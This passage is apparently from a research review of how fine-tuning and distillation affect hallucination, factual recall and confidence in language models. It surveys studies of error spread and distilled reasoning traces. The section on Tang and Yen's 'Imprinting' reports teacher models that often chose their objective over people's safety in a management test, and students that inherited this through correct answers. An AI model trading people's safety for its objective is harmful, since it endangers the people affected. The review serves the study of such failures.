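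Training only on the best-known facts does not give the best accuracy, though. The model trained on highly known facts scored 40.5% at its peak, while the one trained on maybe-known facts scored 43.6%. About four fifths of the difference came from maybe-known test questions, where the second model got 69.9% right and the first 60.1%. So fine-tuning can also make half-remembered facts easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence against the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a model that learned only a format would be equally accurate whichever facts it was trained on.

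They also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". At its peak, the model trained on the half-unknown set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, against 43 right and 57 wrong for the model that answered everything. After 50 passes, it answered slightly fewer questions but was still right on 61.8% of those it answered. Both this view and the guessing view predict that the new labels would do less damage, the first because they gave the model no new facts to store and the second because they no longer reward a guess.

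Gekhman and colleagues think guessing is the more likely explanation. After fine-tuning, their models' accuracy fell by up to 14 points on the kinds of question covered in the training data, and by up to 6 points on seven kinds that were not. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made a model worse at saying who founded a company. They think this points to a general habit of answering without support from what the model knows. A model that misses a question it used to answer may have lost the fact or may still hold it, and they count both cases as hallucination. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports later experiments on interference between facts.

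The study used one model and one-line answers. It made 50 passes over the training data, far more than most chat models get. Ghosh and colleagues made three. A developer who makes a few passes over mostly familiar material can expect a smaller fall than the study's drop from 95.6% to 55.8%.

### Tracing false phrases to training answers

If new answers disturb old ones, it may be possible to trace an error to a particular training answer. Ghosh and colleagues tried this in their comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Four experts read answers from fully fine-tuned models and marked phrases that were false or did not help answer the question. About 72% of the marked phrases also occurred in the training data, and about 89% of the tokens in the marked phrases were not the base model's top prediction.

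One question was about the longest and shortest words in English. The base model had the right knowledge, according to Ghosh and colleagues, but a fully fine-tuned model made two errors in a short answer. The experts traced one part of its answer to a training example about the longest basketball tournament and another to an example about the smallest atom. A second model drew on an example about languages. LoRA models answered the question correctly.

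The experts then looked for a source for 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases chosen at random from fully fine-tuned models. For 87% of the phrases, they found a training example about a similar concept and judged it to be the cause. For 500 phrases from LoRA models, the figure was 13.9%.

These percentages are hard to fit together. If only 72% of such phrases occur in the data, the experts could have found sources for 87% only by accepting examples that did not contain the phrase, or by starting from phrases that the search had already found. The first explanation seems more likely, because a keyword from the faulty answer appeared in the supposed source only 61.6% of the time. The questions and their supposed sources were also not very close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.418 on an automatic measure where identical texts score 1. An expert who can choose more freely among thousands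 of examples can more easily find one that seems related.

Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often the experts could trace correct phrases to similar training examples. If that rate were also 87%, the result would show that full fine-tuning makes a model borrow a lot of wording, both true and false, but it would explain little about why some of the wording is false. The low rate for LoRA partly makes up for the missing figure. Chance resemblances should appear there too, so the low rate suggests that most of the 87% is real borrowing, provided that the experts didn't know which kind of model had written each phrase. However, the fully fine-tuned models were probably trained with too high a learning rate, which would encourage copying.

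The marked phrases also include true ones. When asked what causes the northern lights, a model trained on Dolly listed good places to see them, copying a training answer to a different question about the northern lights. The list was useless to the person asking, but no stored fact was disturbed.

Apart from some individual cases in an appendix, the evidence that the training examples caused the errors is the experts' judgment. A stronger test would be to delete the basketball example, train the model again and ask it about the longest word. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, instead added texts one at a time. With a language model's help, they wrote 1,320 short texts, most of them odd or untrue, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the color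 vermilion. In a separate run for each text, they included it in 20 to 40 consecutive training steps while a model was learning from Alpaca's answers or from Wikipedia, and then gave the model unrelated sentences to complete.

After learning the hurricane text, a model completed a sentence about polluted water by saying that its color is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also applied the word to sand and to human skin. Sun and colleagues measured this spread as

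$$S = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}\right],$$

the average factor by which the keyword's probability rises over a set of unrelated sentence openings $c$. If "vermilion" goes from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000 after "The color of sand typically is", that opening contributes a factor of 100, though the model will still hardly ever write it. The spread was much weaker where the opening concerned a different kind of thing, such as a country or a job.

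Because only the added text changed, this experiment establishes cause. Sun and colleagues could predict the spread from the probability the model gave the keyword in its original sentence before training. The spread was strong when that probability was below about one in 1,000 and slight when it was higher. The pattern held for three families of models. Repeating one text for dozens of consecutive steps is more extreme than ordinary fine-tuning, but human-written answers often contain claims that a model would have considered improbable. For example, the base model in Becker and colleagues' study would have given a low probability to the statement that dark matter makes up 85% of matter. Two methods, one of which discarded the largest weight changes, cut the spread by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the text.

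### How one update changes the answer to another question

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, offers a mathematical account of why an answer spreads from one question to another. Suppose that a model takes one training step on question $B$ with the target answer $y_B$. For a one-token answer, the step changes the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another question, $A$, by

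$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid A) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(A)\;\mathcal{K}(A,B)\;\mathcal{G}(B, y_B).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each of the other factors has its own job:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the model's error on question $B$: the probability it gives to each possible answer, minus 1 for the target. It points the update towards the target and shrinks as the model learns it.
- $\mathcal{K}$ is the similarity of the two questions from the model's point of view. It is large when the same weights affect the answers to both.
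- $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

For longer answers, the effect is a sum over the tokens of the training answer. The formula is accurate only for small steps.

An example with made-up numbers shows what similarity does. Both questions ask where somebody was born, and the model considers only Malmö, Aarhus and Oslo. For person $B$ it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, but the training answer is Aarhus. The error $\mathcal{G}$ is therefore (0.5, −0.9, 0.4). With an exaggerated learning rate of 1 and a similarity of 0.8, the scores for person $A$ change by −0.40, +0.72 and −0.32. Person $A$ was born in Malmö, and the model used to say so:

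| Answer for person A | Before the step | After it, with similarity 0.8 | After it, with similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö (correct) | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| Aarhus | 20% | 43% | 22% |
| Oslo | 20% | 15% | 20% |

When the similarity is high, the model now gives the wrong city for person $A$, even though the training example was true and was not about $A$.

Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts and answers from two public collections. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the details. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probability of several kinds of answer during training. Rewordings of the correct answer became more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifted to the exact training answer. Good answers to prompts outside the training set also rose and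 then fell in probability. But when they paired a prompt with the training answer to a different prompt, the probability of that mismatched answer kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than that of the correct answer.

They attribute the rise to two effects. The mismatched answer becomes a little more likely because it resembles the correct answer, and it gets a larger boost because the model is also learning it as the answer to its own question. Only the first effect applies to answers from outside the training set, and it weakens as training continues.

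This comes close to measuring whether a model answers question A with the answer to question B, but Ren and Sutherland rightly call their explanation of hallucination hypothetical. They did not count false statements, and an answer can become many times more likely and still be too improbable for the model ever to write. Some of the rise in likelihood may also come from the model learning the text of an answer regardless of the question. The curves are averages over 500 prompts, so they don't show how much the similarity of the questions matters. The thesis illustrates the idea with a model that calls "fscore", a nonexistent Python function that forum posts mention informally, but that error comes from pre-training text, not a fine-tuning answer.

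### Attention to the name in the question

Another account concerns which words in the question a model uses. When a model predicts the next token, it uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To say where a particular person was born, the model needs to give enough weight to the name. If most of the weight goes to "where" and "born", it can only give a typical birthplace.

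*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, a 2024 paper, proved that training can cause such an imbalance in a very simple one-layer model. Training on little-known facts moves attention from the name to the general words, and training on well-known facts moves it back. The theory therefore predicts, oddly, that a model will answer questions about obscure facts better after fine-tuning on famous facts than on other obscure ones. The paper confirmed this with Llama 2 and Mistral.

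Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the effect directly. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught a base model, usually Qwen2.5-1.5B, the details of 2,000 of them, and left the other 1,000 unknown. Of the 2,000 known people, they used half as known facts for fine-tuning and half for test questions. They could therefore control exactly what the model knew, which Gekhman and colleagues could only estimate.

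They then replaced all the known facts of one kind, such as birth years, with unknown ones and fully fine-tuned the model for three passes through the data. Its accuracy on test questions of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on Wikidata questions about real facts that the model had been able to answer, and fell somewhat less on the other kinds of fact about the invented people. As the share of unknown facts grew, the model's attention to the person's name decreased and it made more errors.

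Dang and colleagues' model was harmed after only three passes, though it needed about 20 to learn most of the new facts. This conflicts with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that unknown facts do little damage until the model has learned them. But Dang and colleagues' model was probably much smaller than PaLM 2-S, and it had only recently learned the facts it was losing, which may have made them easier to disturb.

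Accuracy depended most on whether all the training facts of a given kind were unknown. It declined gently when Dang and colleagues made a small share of the birth years unknown and kept the known ones, but dropped steeply when they kept only the unknown ones, even if there were few of them. Part of that drop may come from having fewer training questions about birth years. Still, the result suggests that the overall share of unknown facts in a training set is a poor guide to the risk.

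To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that kept the output of the attention layers close to its value before fine-tuning. The model then made far fewer errors on the affected kind of fact and on the Wikidata questions. This is good evidence that changes in attention contribute to the errors. The evidence that attention to the name specifically matters is weaker, because on the Wikidata questions the penalized model gave the name even less attention than before and still did better.

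Changing the order of training also helped. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unknown facts and saved a set of known facts, a fifth of the total, for the end. The model's attention to names recovered, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked much less well. Accuracy recovered even for kinds of fact that the final portion did not include, so most of that knowledge must have survived the training on unknown facts.

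Dang and colleagues also measured which kind of similarity carries the errors from one task to another, something that Ren and Sutherland's averages leave open. They trained models on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested them on variants that differed in wording, in meaning or in both:

| Test task compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
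| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the meaning, which made little difference. "Similar wording" may therefore describe the errors that Ghosh and colleagues traced better than their own phrase, "similar concepts". For example, the longest word in English and the longest basketball tournament have very little in common except how people ask about them.

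## The view that copied answers can carry real ability

According to a fourth view of fine-tuning, imitation often passes on real ability as well as style, and it can also make a model more truthful. A training answer can improve or harm a model's answers to similarly worded questions. A basketball tournament is irrelevant to an answer about long words, but a model that learns from a worked solution how to total the price of pastries can use the same method for bread or shoes.

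### Truthfulness before and after instruction tuning

The claim that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions) reduces hallucination goes back at least to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it again on 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on TruthfulQA and on FaithDial, a set of conversations in which the prompt includes a passage of background knowledge. A reply counts as faithful if the passage supports it.

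The instruction-tuned versions did significantly better on both tests, according to GPT-4 and Critic, a classifier that detects unsupported replies. Of the measures compared, GPT-4's ratings agreed best with human judgments, though far from perfectly. Their agreement averaged 0.74 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.50 to 0.56 and perfect agreement gets 1.

Kulkarni and colleagues report the statistical significance of the differences but not their size. Refusals may account for some of the differences, since the Gemma models often declined to answer and both judges rewarded this. Many released chat models have also had preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so their performance can't be attributed to imitation alone.

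The choice of tests matters more. FaithDial supplies the facts in the prompt, and TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, so a model could improve on both and still make up details about a person's career. The result is therefore compatible with the view that imitation teaches models to guess.

### Large-scale distillation

Developers have relied heavily on the idea that a stronger model's answers carry ability. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to describe how distillation from American models grew from academic experiments into common industrial practice. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting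 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.

A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much it contributed, because nobody knows how good the same models would have been without it. Smaller experiments can compare models trained with and without distillation.

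### Copying a teacher's reasoning

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. A student model, trained on another model's traces, can benefit from surprisingly few of them. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues notably improved reasoning with fewer than 920 examples. But students also pick up the style of the traces. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a student of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding words about as often as its teacher. The student might have learned to reason, or only to write like a model that reasons.

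Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested this by having an ordinary chat model imitate the style of reasoning traces. They first analyzed 17,000 successful traces and found four recurring kinds of turning point. The model writes "Wait" when it finds an error, "Let me check" when it tests a result, "What if" when it considers another approach, and "Now I see how" when it combines several ideas into a conclusion. They then told GPT-4o, which has no specialized training in reasoning, to solve problems using the same stages and phrases.

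This gave them about 18,000 traces from R1 and as many from GPT-4o, all with correct final answers. They made two further training sets as controls. One contained GPT-4o's traces altered to lead to a wrong answer, and the other had only the questions and correct answers from R1's set, with no working. They fine-tuned three models, all of which could already follow instructions, and tested them on 500 competition problems in mathematics:

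| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Correct answers without working | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o's working, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o's working, correct answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's working, correct answers | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

Training on GPT-4o's imitation of the style produced 87% of the gain from training on R1's traces in the smallest model, 95% in the middle one and 54% in the largest. Even traces with wrong answers helped. Despite their title, Lippmann and Yang write that they "do not claim that style alone improves reasoning", because the altered traces still contain correct reasoning up to the answer. The instructions also told GPT-4o to restate the problem, consider alternatives and test intermediate results, and a student that copies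 those steps has learned a procedure as well as wording. No training set had the phrases without the steps, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the teacher, GPT-4o, solved five when it used the new instructions. The Qwen model also solved five before training, and it solved 14 after training on GPT-4o's traces. The traces were better than GPT-4o's average work, because it had up to five attempts at each training problem and Lippmann and Yang discarded the wrong ones. Still, Qwen can hardly have copied the ability to solve 14 problems from a teacher that solves five. Most of the gain probably came from ability that Qwen already had and that longer, self-checking work brought out. The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain the gain in the same way. The improvement is still real for somebody who needs the problems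 solved, whichever explanation is right.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, approached the question from the other side, as a defense against companies that copy a model without permission. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it wrote in dense jargon, wandered off to an irrelevant problem or followed a wrong path before correcting itself. The teacher's answers remained largely correct, but students learned less from them. This is further evidence that the form of a trace matters, although a digression or a dead end also changes the reasoning. (Ngo and Chattopadhyay say that the synthetic traces in *Style over Substance* taught students more than R1's did. In fact R1's traces gave the better score in eight of the nine comparisons and an equal one in the ninth.)

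A teacher model's style can also be wrong for a particular student model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that small models could do worse in mathematics after training on a stronger model's polished answers than on their own, even though the polished answers scored higher for quality. It attributes the difference to a style that is harder for small models to learn. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* gives a similar explanation for why training on another model's outputs can damage a model. For instance, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual way after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

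### Longer working on every problem

People take longer over hard problems, and a model that reasons efficiently should also write more on them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether student models learn this from their teacher model. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to a man who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan, failed, and forgot his own walk. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher.

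The study compared DeepSeek R1 with six of its distilled students and six instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes, using reasoning problems for which human response times were available. The correlation between the length of R1's traces and the human times was 0.64. It was only 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.53 for the models without distillation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students lengthen their working by a roughly fixed factor of 2.44, regardless of how hard the problem is.

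That factor is not a simple ratio of lengths. It is the slope $N$ in

$$\frac{\text{student's average tokens}}{\text{student's accuracy}} \approx N \times \frac{\text{original model's average tokens}}{\text{original model's accuracy}}.$$

If the original model writes 400 tokens on average and gets 80% of the problems right, its value on this measure is 500. With $N = 2.44$, the student's value should be 1,220. If the student gets 90% right, it writes 1,098 tokens on average, about 2.7 times as many as the original. Because the measure uses averages over many problems, it also can't show that a student lengthens its answers to easy and hard problems equally. The weak correlation with human times is better evidence that students allocate their effort badly.

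The students still solved more problems than the original models. Average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, and accuracy on syllogisms rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. The gain was only 2.3 points on everyday questions about causes, where no formal method applies, and three of the six students did worse there than their original models. Hu and colleagues suggest that the students imitate length without judgment because supervised fine-tuning cannot mark which steps mattered. The student's loss gives a filler word the same weight as a decisive step. R1 developed its long traces in reinforcement learning, where a chain of steps persisted only if it helped to reach a correct answer.

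### Why facts are harder to pass on

A method learned from one problem works on others, but learning that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District doesn't help a model name any other capital. So a training set has to contain every fact it is meant to teach, and the model usually has to see each one many times. Dang and colleagues' small model needed about 20 passes to learn most of its new facts, whereas Lippmann and Yang's student models made their large gains in mathematics after five passes.

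He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found the same contrast with a richer form of distillation. Mid-training comes between pre-training and fine-tuning, and continues training a base model on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. The student was a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and it trained on another 60 billion. At each position, it learned from both the actual next token and the probabilities a teacher gave every possible next token. The teachers were chat models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

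Distillation improved the student's reasoning more than training on the text alone did. But with every teacher and setting He and colleagues tried, the student recalled fewer facts on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third set of short factual questions. When they trained a student from scratch on the same mixture of text, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and recall. The text can't explain the difference, so they looked at the teacher's confidence and how much the student had already learned.

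The mathematics shows why an uncertain teacher helps so little. Suppose that the next token in the text completes a fact correctly. Let $s$ be the probability that the student gives to this token, $t$ the probability that the teacher gives to it, and $\alpha$ the share of the loss that comes from the teacher. In the standard form of distillation, the pull on the token's score is

$$(1-\alpha)(1-s) + \alpha\,(t-s).$$

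The first term comes from the text and draws the student towards a probability of 1. The second draws it only as far as the teacher's own probability. These are the results for a student that gives the correct token a probability of 0.05, with made-up values for the teacher:

| Source of training | Teacher's probability | Pull towards the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone ($\alpha = 0$) | none | 0.95 |
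| Equal shares, confident teacher | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal shares, uncertain teacher | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Uncertain teacher alone ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

He and colleagues measured about the same weakening as in the table's third row. With equal shares, the pull was about half as strong as usual for the facts the teacher was most uncertain about.

Those are also the facts the student still has to learn during mid-training. When He and colleagues divided factual questions into five groups by the 7-billion-parameter teacher's uncertainty, they found that pre-training had already taught the student 67% of the answers in the most certain group and 5% in the least certain. The teacher's next-token predictions were much more certain in mathematics, so the student received a strong signal.

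The proposed remedy is to copy the teacher only at tokens where it is confident and to learn from the text everywhere else. This raised the reasoning score to between 1.6 and 1.7 times that of training on text alone, and kept about 97% of the factual recall. The remaining gap in recall disappeared after the usual fine-tuning.

A student trained on an uncertain teacher's written answers sees one token at each position, without the teacher's probabilities. The pull towards that token is $1-s$, where $s$ is the probability the student already gives it, even if the teacher was only guessing. The student therefore gets a strong signal, often towards a wrong token, where the teacher's probabilities would have given a weak one. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) recommends averaging over several answers from the teacher to each question. If the teacher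 would give somebody's birth year as 1989 half the time and as 1990 or 1991 otherwise, a single answer presents one year as certain, while ten answers show roughly how uncertain the teacher is. Cui and Pei prove that the noise falls in proportion to the number of answers in a simple statistical model, and they report fewer hallucinations when they apply the idea to language models.

### Inheriting confidence

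A student model can learn the wrong degree of confidence even when it is trained on a teacher's full probabilities. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that gave its answers to algebra problems an average probability of 74.5% but got only 44.7% right. A student trained on these probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, a gap of 21 points. A second student learned from a small classifier that read the teacher's internal activity instead of its output. This student averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, so the teacher's internal activity contained a better estimate than its output did.

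Imitation can pass on good estimates as easily as bad ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared student models that differed only in the confidence they were trained to state. One copied the original model's stated confidence, while another copied an estimate drawn from the original model's internal activity. In the quarter of cases where the original model had most overstated its confidence, the first student's stated confidence differed from the internal estimate by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second's by no more than 0.16.

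The risk is greatest when the teacher has information that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyzes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. If the teacher can see extra evidence, its high probabilities reflect that evidence. The student has to match those probabilities without seeing the evidence, so it learns to sound certain. Gao makes the same argument about behavior cloning, where the expert is a human instead of a model.

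For factual questions, the main evidence comes from Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. Some of their student models gave fluent, confident and false answers to questions that they had answered correctly before distillation. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning had trained the teacher models to guess and that the students learned to guess from them. But they had deliberately made these students' teachers hard to learn from. One student's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 68.9% to 27.6%, a drop that is not typical of distillation.

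Their evidence for the inherited habit is the gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts was right and how often the majority was. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the gap was 26 points for a badly taught Gemma student and 36 points for the same model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a wide gap doesn't show that a model has inherited the habit.

Zhan and colleagues also tested unaltered teachers. They took right and wrong answers that a smaller model had written to the same questions, and checked which ones the teacher's scores favored. The largest Qwen teacher favored a wrong answer on 35% to 38% of mathematics questions, but on 66% of the questions in superGPQA, a difficult test of specialist knowledge. The largest Gemma teacher did so on 22% to 26% of the mathematics questions and 38% of the superGPQA questions. A student that follows these scores will often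 move towards an error, especially where the answer depends on knowledge. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), it is largely untested how far calibration carries over to longer work, where a student acts as an agent.

### Dispositions in correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that training a model only on a teacher's correct answers isn't enough to keep it from inheriting the teacher's faults. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B that were about equally capable but differed in how often they avoided harm. In a test where a model manages an operation and must sometimes choose between its objective and people's safety, one version avoided harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. Both then answered ordinary science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once,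 and trained smaller models on those correct answers.

The students improved on MMLU-Pro, even in subjects that the training questions didn't cover. They also picked up their teachers' dispositions. A 7-billion-parameter student of the cautious teacher avoided harm 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a student of the other teacher, although none of the training answers concerned safety.

Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have produced different words, often ordinary ones. Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points in one pair and from 23.5 to 9.5 in another. Leaving out the same number of other tokens did not produce a similar reduction. The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers. It was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and one student of those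 teachers hardly showed it.

Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance, not factual accuracy. But a readiness to guess is also a disposition, and a developer who checks only whether the training answers are right can't be sure that the fine-tuned model hasn't picked it up from the model it imitates.

The case for imitation is strongest for methods that apply to many problems, such as algebra, formal logic or checking one's own work. It helps if the developer can verify the answers and the teacher's style suits the student. Distillation can also strengthen a model's grasp of common facts that the teacher is confident about. Distillation is least suited to obscure facts, like those missing from the biography of Maja Jager.

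## When longer and more detailed answers help, and when they add errors

A model trained to write four paragraphs about any person will do so even when it has learned too little about that person to fill them accurately. The extra errors might come from the length itself, because the model runs out of learned facts before the answer ends. They might also come from the content of long training answers, which include detailed claims that the base model can't recall. Training a model to copy such claims could teach it to guess. Shortening the training answers would address the first cause, while removing only the unfamiliar claims would address the second and let the answers stay long.

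### Long expert answers and their short rewrites

Ghosh and colleagues tried shortening. They gave GPT-4 the long, thorough answers in LIMA and told it to keep only what was helpful and factual, to cut whatever merely added depth, and to leave code and summaries alone. The resulting set, LIMA-Simple, has the same questions, but its answers average 523 units in length against 2,504 in the original. (The paper calls the units tokens, but all of LIMA has only about 750,000 tokens, or 750 per example, so they are probably characters.)

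They then fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each set. The model trained on LIMA wrote answers of 1,164 units on average, and the other wrote answers of 542. A fivefold difference in the training answers therefore became a twofold difference in the models' own. Four experts compared the two models' answers and sorted the pairs into five categories:

| Outcome | Share of pairs | Example |
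|---|---|---|
| Both accurate, long answer more detailed and preferred | 11.5% | The difference between HTML and JavaScript |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5% | Whether Facebook changed its name |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% | Species of bears that are now extinct |
| Long answer invented facts as it ran on, short one did not | 32.5% | How probability works |
| Long answer wrong in its core facts, short one not | 18.0% | The smallest breed of dog |

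Detail helped on the question about HTML and JavaScript. Both models correctly explained that HTML describes the structure of a web page and that JavaScript makes the page do things. The longer answer added the example of a button that shows or hides part of the page when clicked, and the experts preferred it. Many web pages cover web programming, so the base model had plenty of training text about it.

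The same model did much worse when asked what major works Einstein produced after 1915. It first listed a real 1916 paper, "The Foundation of the General Theory of Relativity", then papers on the quantum theory of the tritium atom, the zinc atom and, in 1939, the silver atom, none of which Einstein wrote. The model trained on short answers named two broad areas of work without listing papers. On another question, the long-answer model gave sensible arguments for and against pirating video games, then wrongly warned that people convicted of piracy go on the sex offender registry. This error may come from a LIMA answer about babysitting licences that mentions such registries.

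In 50.5% of the pairs (the last two rows of the table), the long answer was less accurate than the short one. The table has no category for pairs where the short answer was less accurate, although the paper includes an example. When asked why Apollo 13 failed, the long-answer model correctly gave a ruptured oxygen tank as the cause. The short-answer model gave a crash into the water on landing as the cause and added that the crew were left paralyzed. Without a category for such pairs, the table can't show how often shortening the training answers made the model less accurate.

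In the fourth row, a long answer also counts as the worse one if it contains anything made up, however much true information it adds. In the probability example, a user asked for a maths teacher's explanation, and the long answer included a false formula for the expected return on an investment. The short answer avoided that error but would teach a student almost nothing. It said that probability measures how likely something is, that it differs from certainty, and that one should also consider time and money.

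Some of the long answers failed for reasons that have little to do with detail. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the long-answer model described it as a synthetic fiber related to nylon, then listed uses for it, from helmets to surgical gowns, in a loop until the answer reached its length limit. Such loops are a sign of poor training, and Ghosh and colleagues probably used too high a learning rate for full fine-tuning.

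The third row hides a difference in the other direction. The long answer about extinct bears has 28 entries, including several sea lions, and only the California grizzly belongs there. The short answer has eight entries, all wrong, including two kinds of kitten. Both answers count as completely inaccurate, but the short one has 19 fewer false entries.

GPT-4's grades also favor the short training answers, though it graded models fine-tuned with LoRA, while the experts compared fully fine-tuned ones. The LIMA-Simple model scored 3.70 for helpfulness and the LIMA model 2.89. They scored 2.08 and 2.17 for depth, and 3.16 and 2.94 for factuality. The factuality gap is only 0.22, and elsewhere in the paper Ghosh and colleagues describe a slightly larger gain as no significant improvement. The experts' comparison is therefore better evidence that short training answers reduced hallucination.

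The LIMA-Simple comparison still can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Cutting an answer to a fifth of its length removes most of its facts, and the obscure ones probably go first, since GPT-4 was looking for material that only added depth. The LIMA-Simple model therefore learned to stop sooner, but it was also trained on fewer claims that it couldn't recall. Becker and colleagues' rewritten answers test the effect of content more directly, because they leave out only the claims that the base model couldn't recall. Length is easier to isolate because a researcher can vary it without training the model.

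### Asking one model for different lengths

Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, a chat model OpenAI released in 2024. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, so the model's knowledge and habits stayed the same.

Factual precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range. Length alone can therefore lower accuracy, but the drop in this model was small. Part of the drop may come from the checker, because longer answers probably contain more obscure claims, and true but obscure claims are the hardest to confirm with a web search.

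They tested three explanations, using the biographies. Under error propagation, one false claim leads to others, so errors build up as an answer continues. To look for this, they marked each claim in an answer 0 if it was supported and 1 if it was not, and calculated the correlation between claims $k$ places apart:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{n-k}\,d_n}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}.$$

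Here $d_i$ is the mark of claim $i$ minus the average mark, and $n$ is the number of claims. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims two or more apart. If 8% of all claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim has about a 17% chance of being false when it follows a false one and a 7% chance when it follows a true one. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of 0.18 between neighboring claims.

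They also planted errors. They took the first sentence of each biography, changed a fact in it and had the model continue from there. For Harrison Ford, for example, they moved his birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The precision of each part was as follows:

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
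| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

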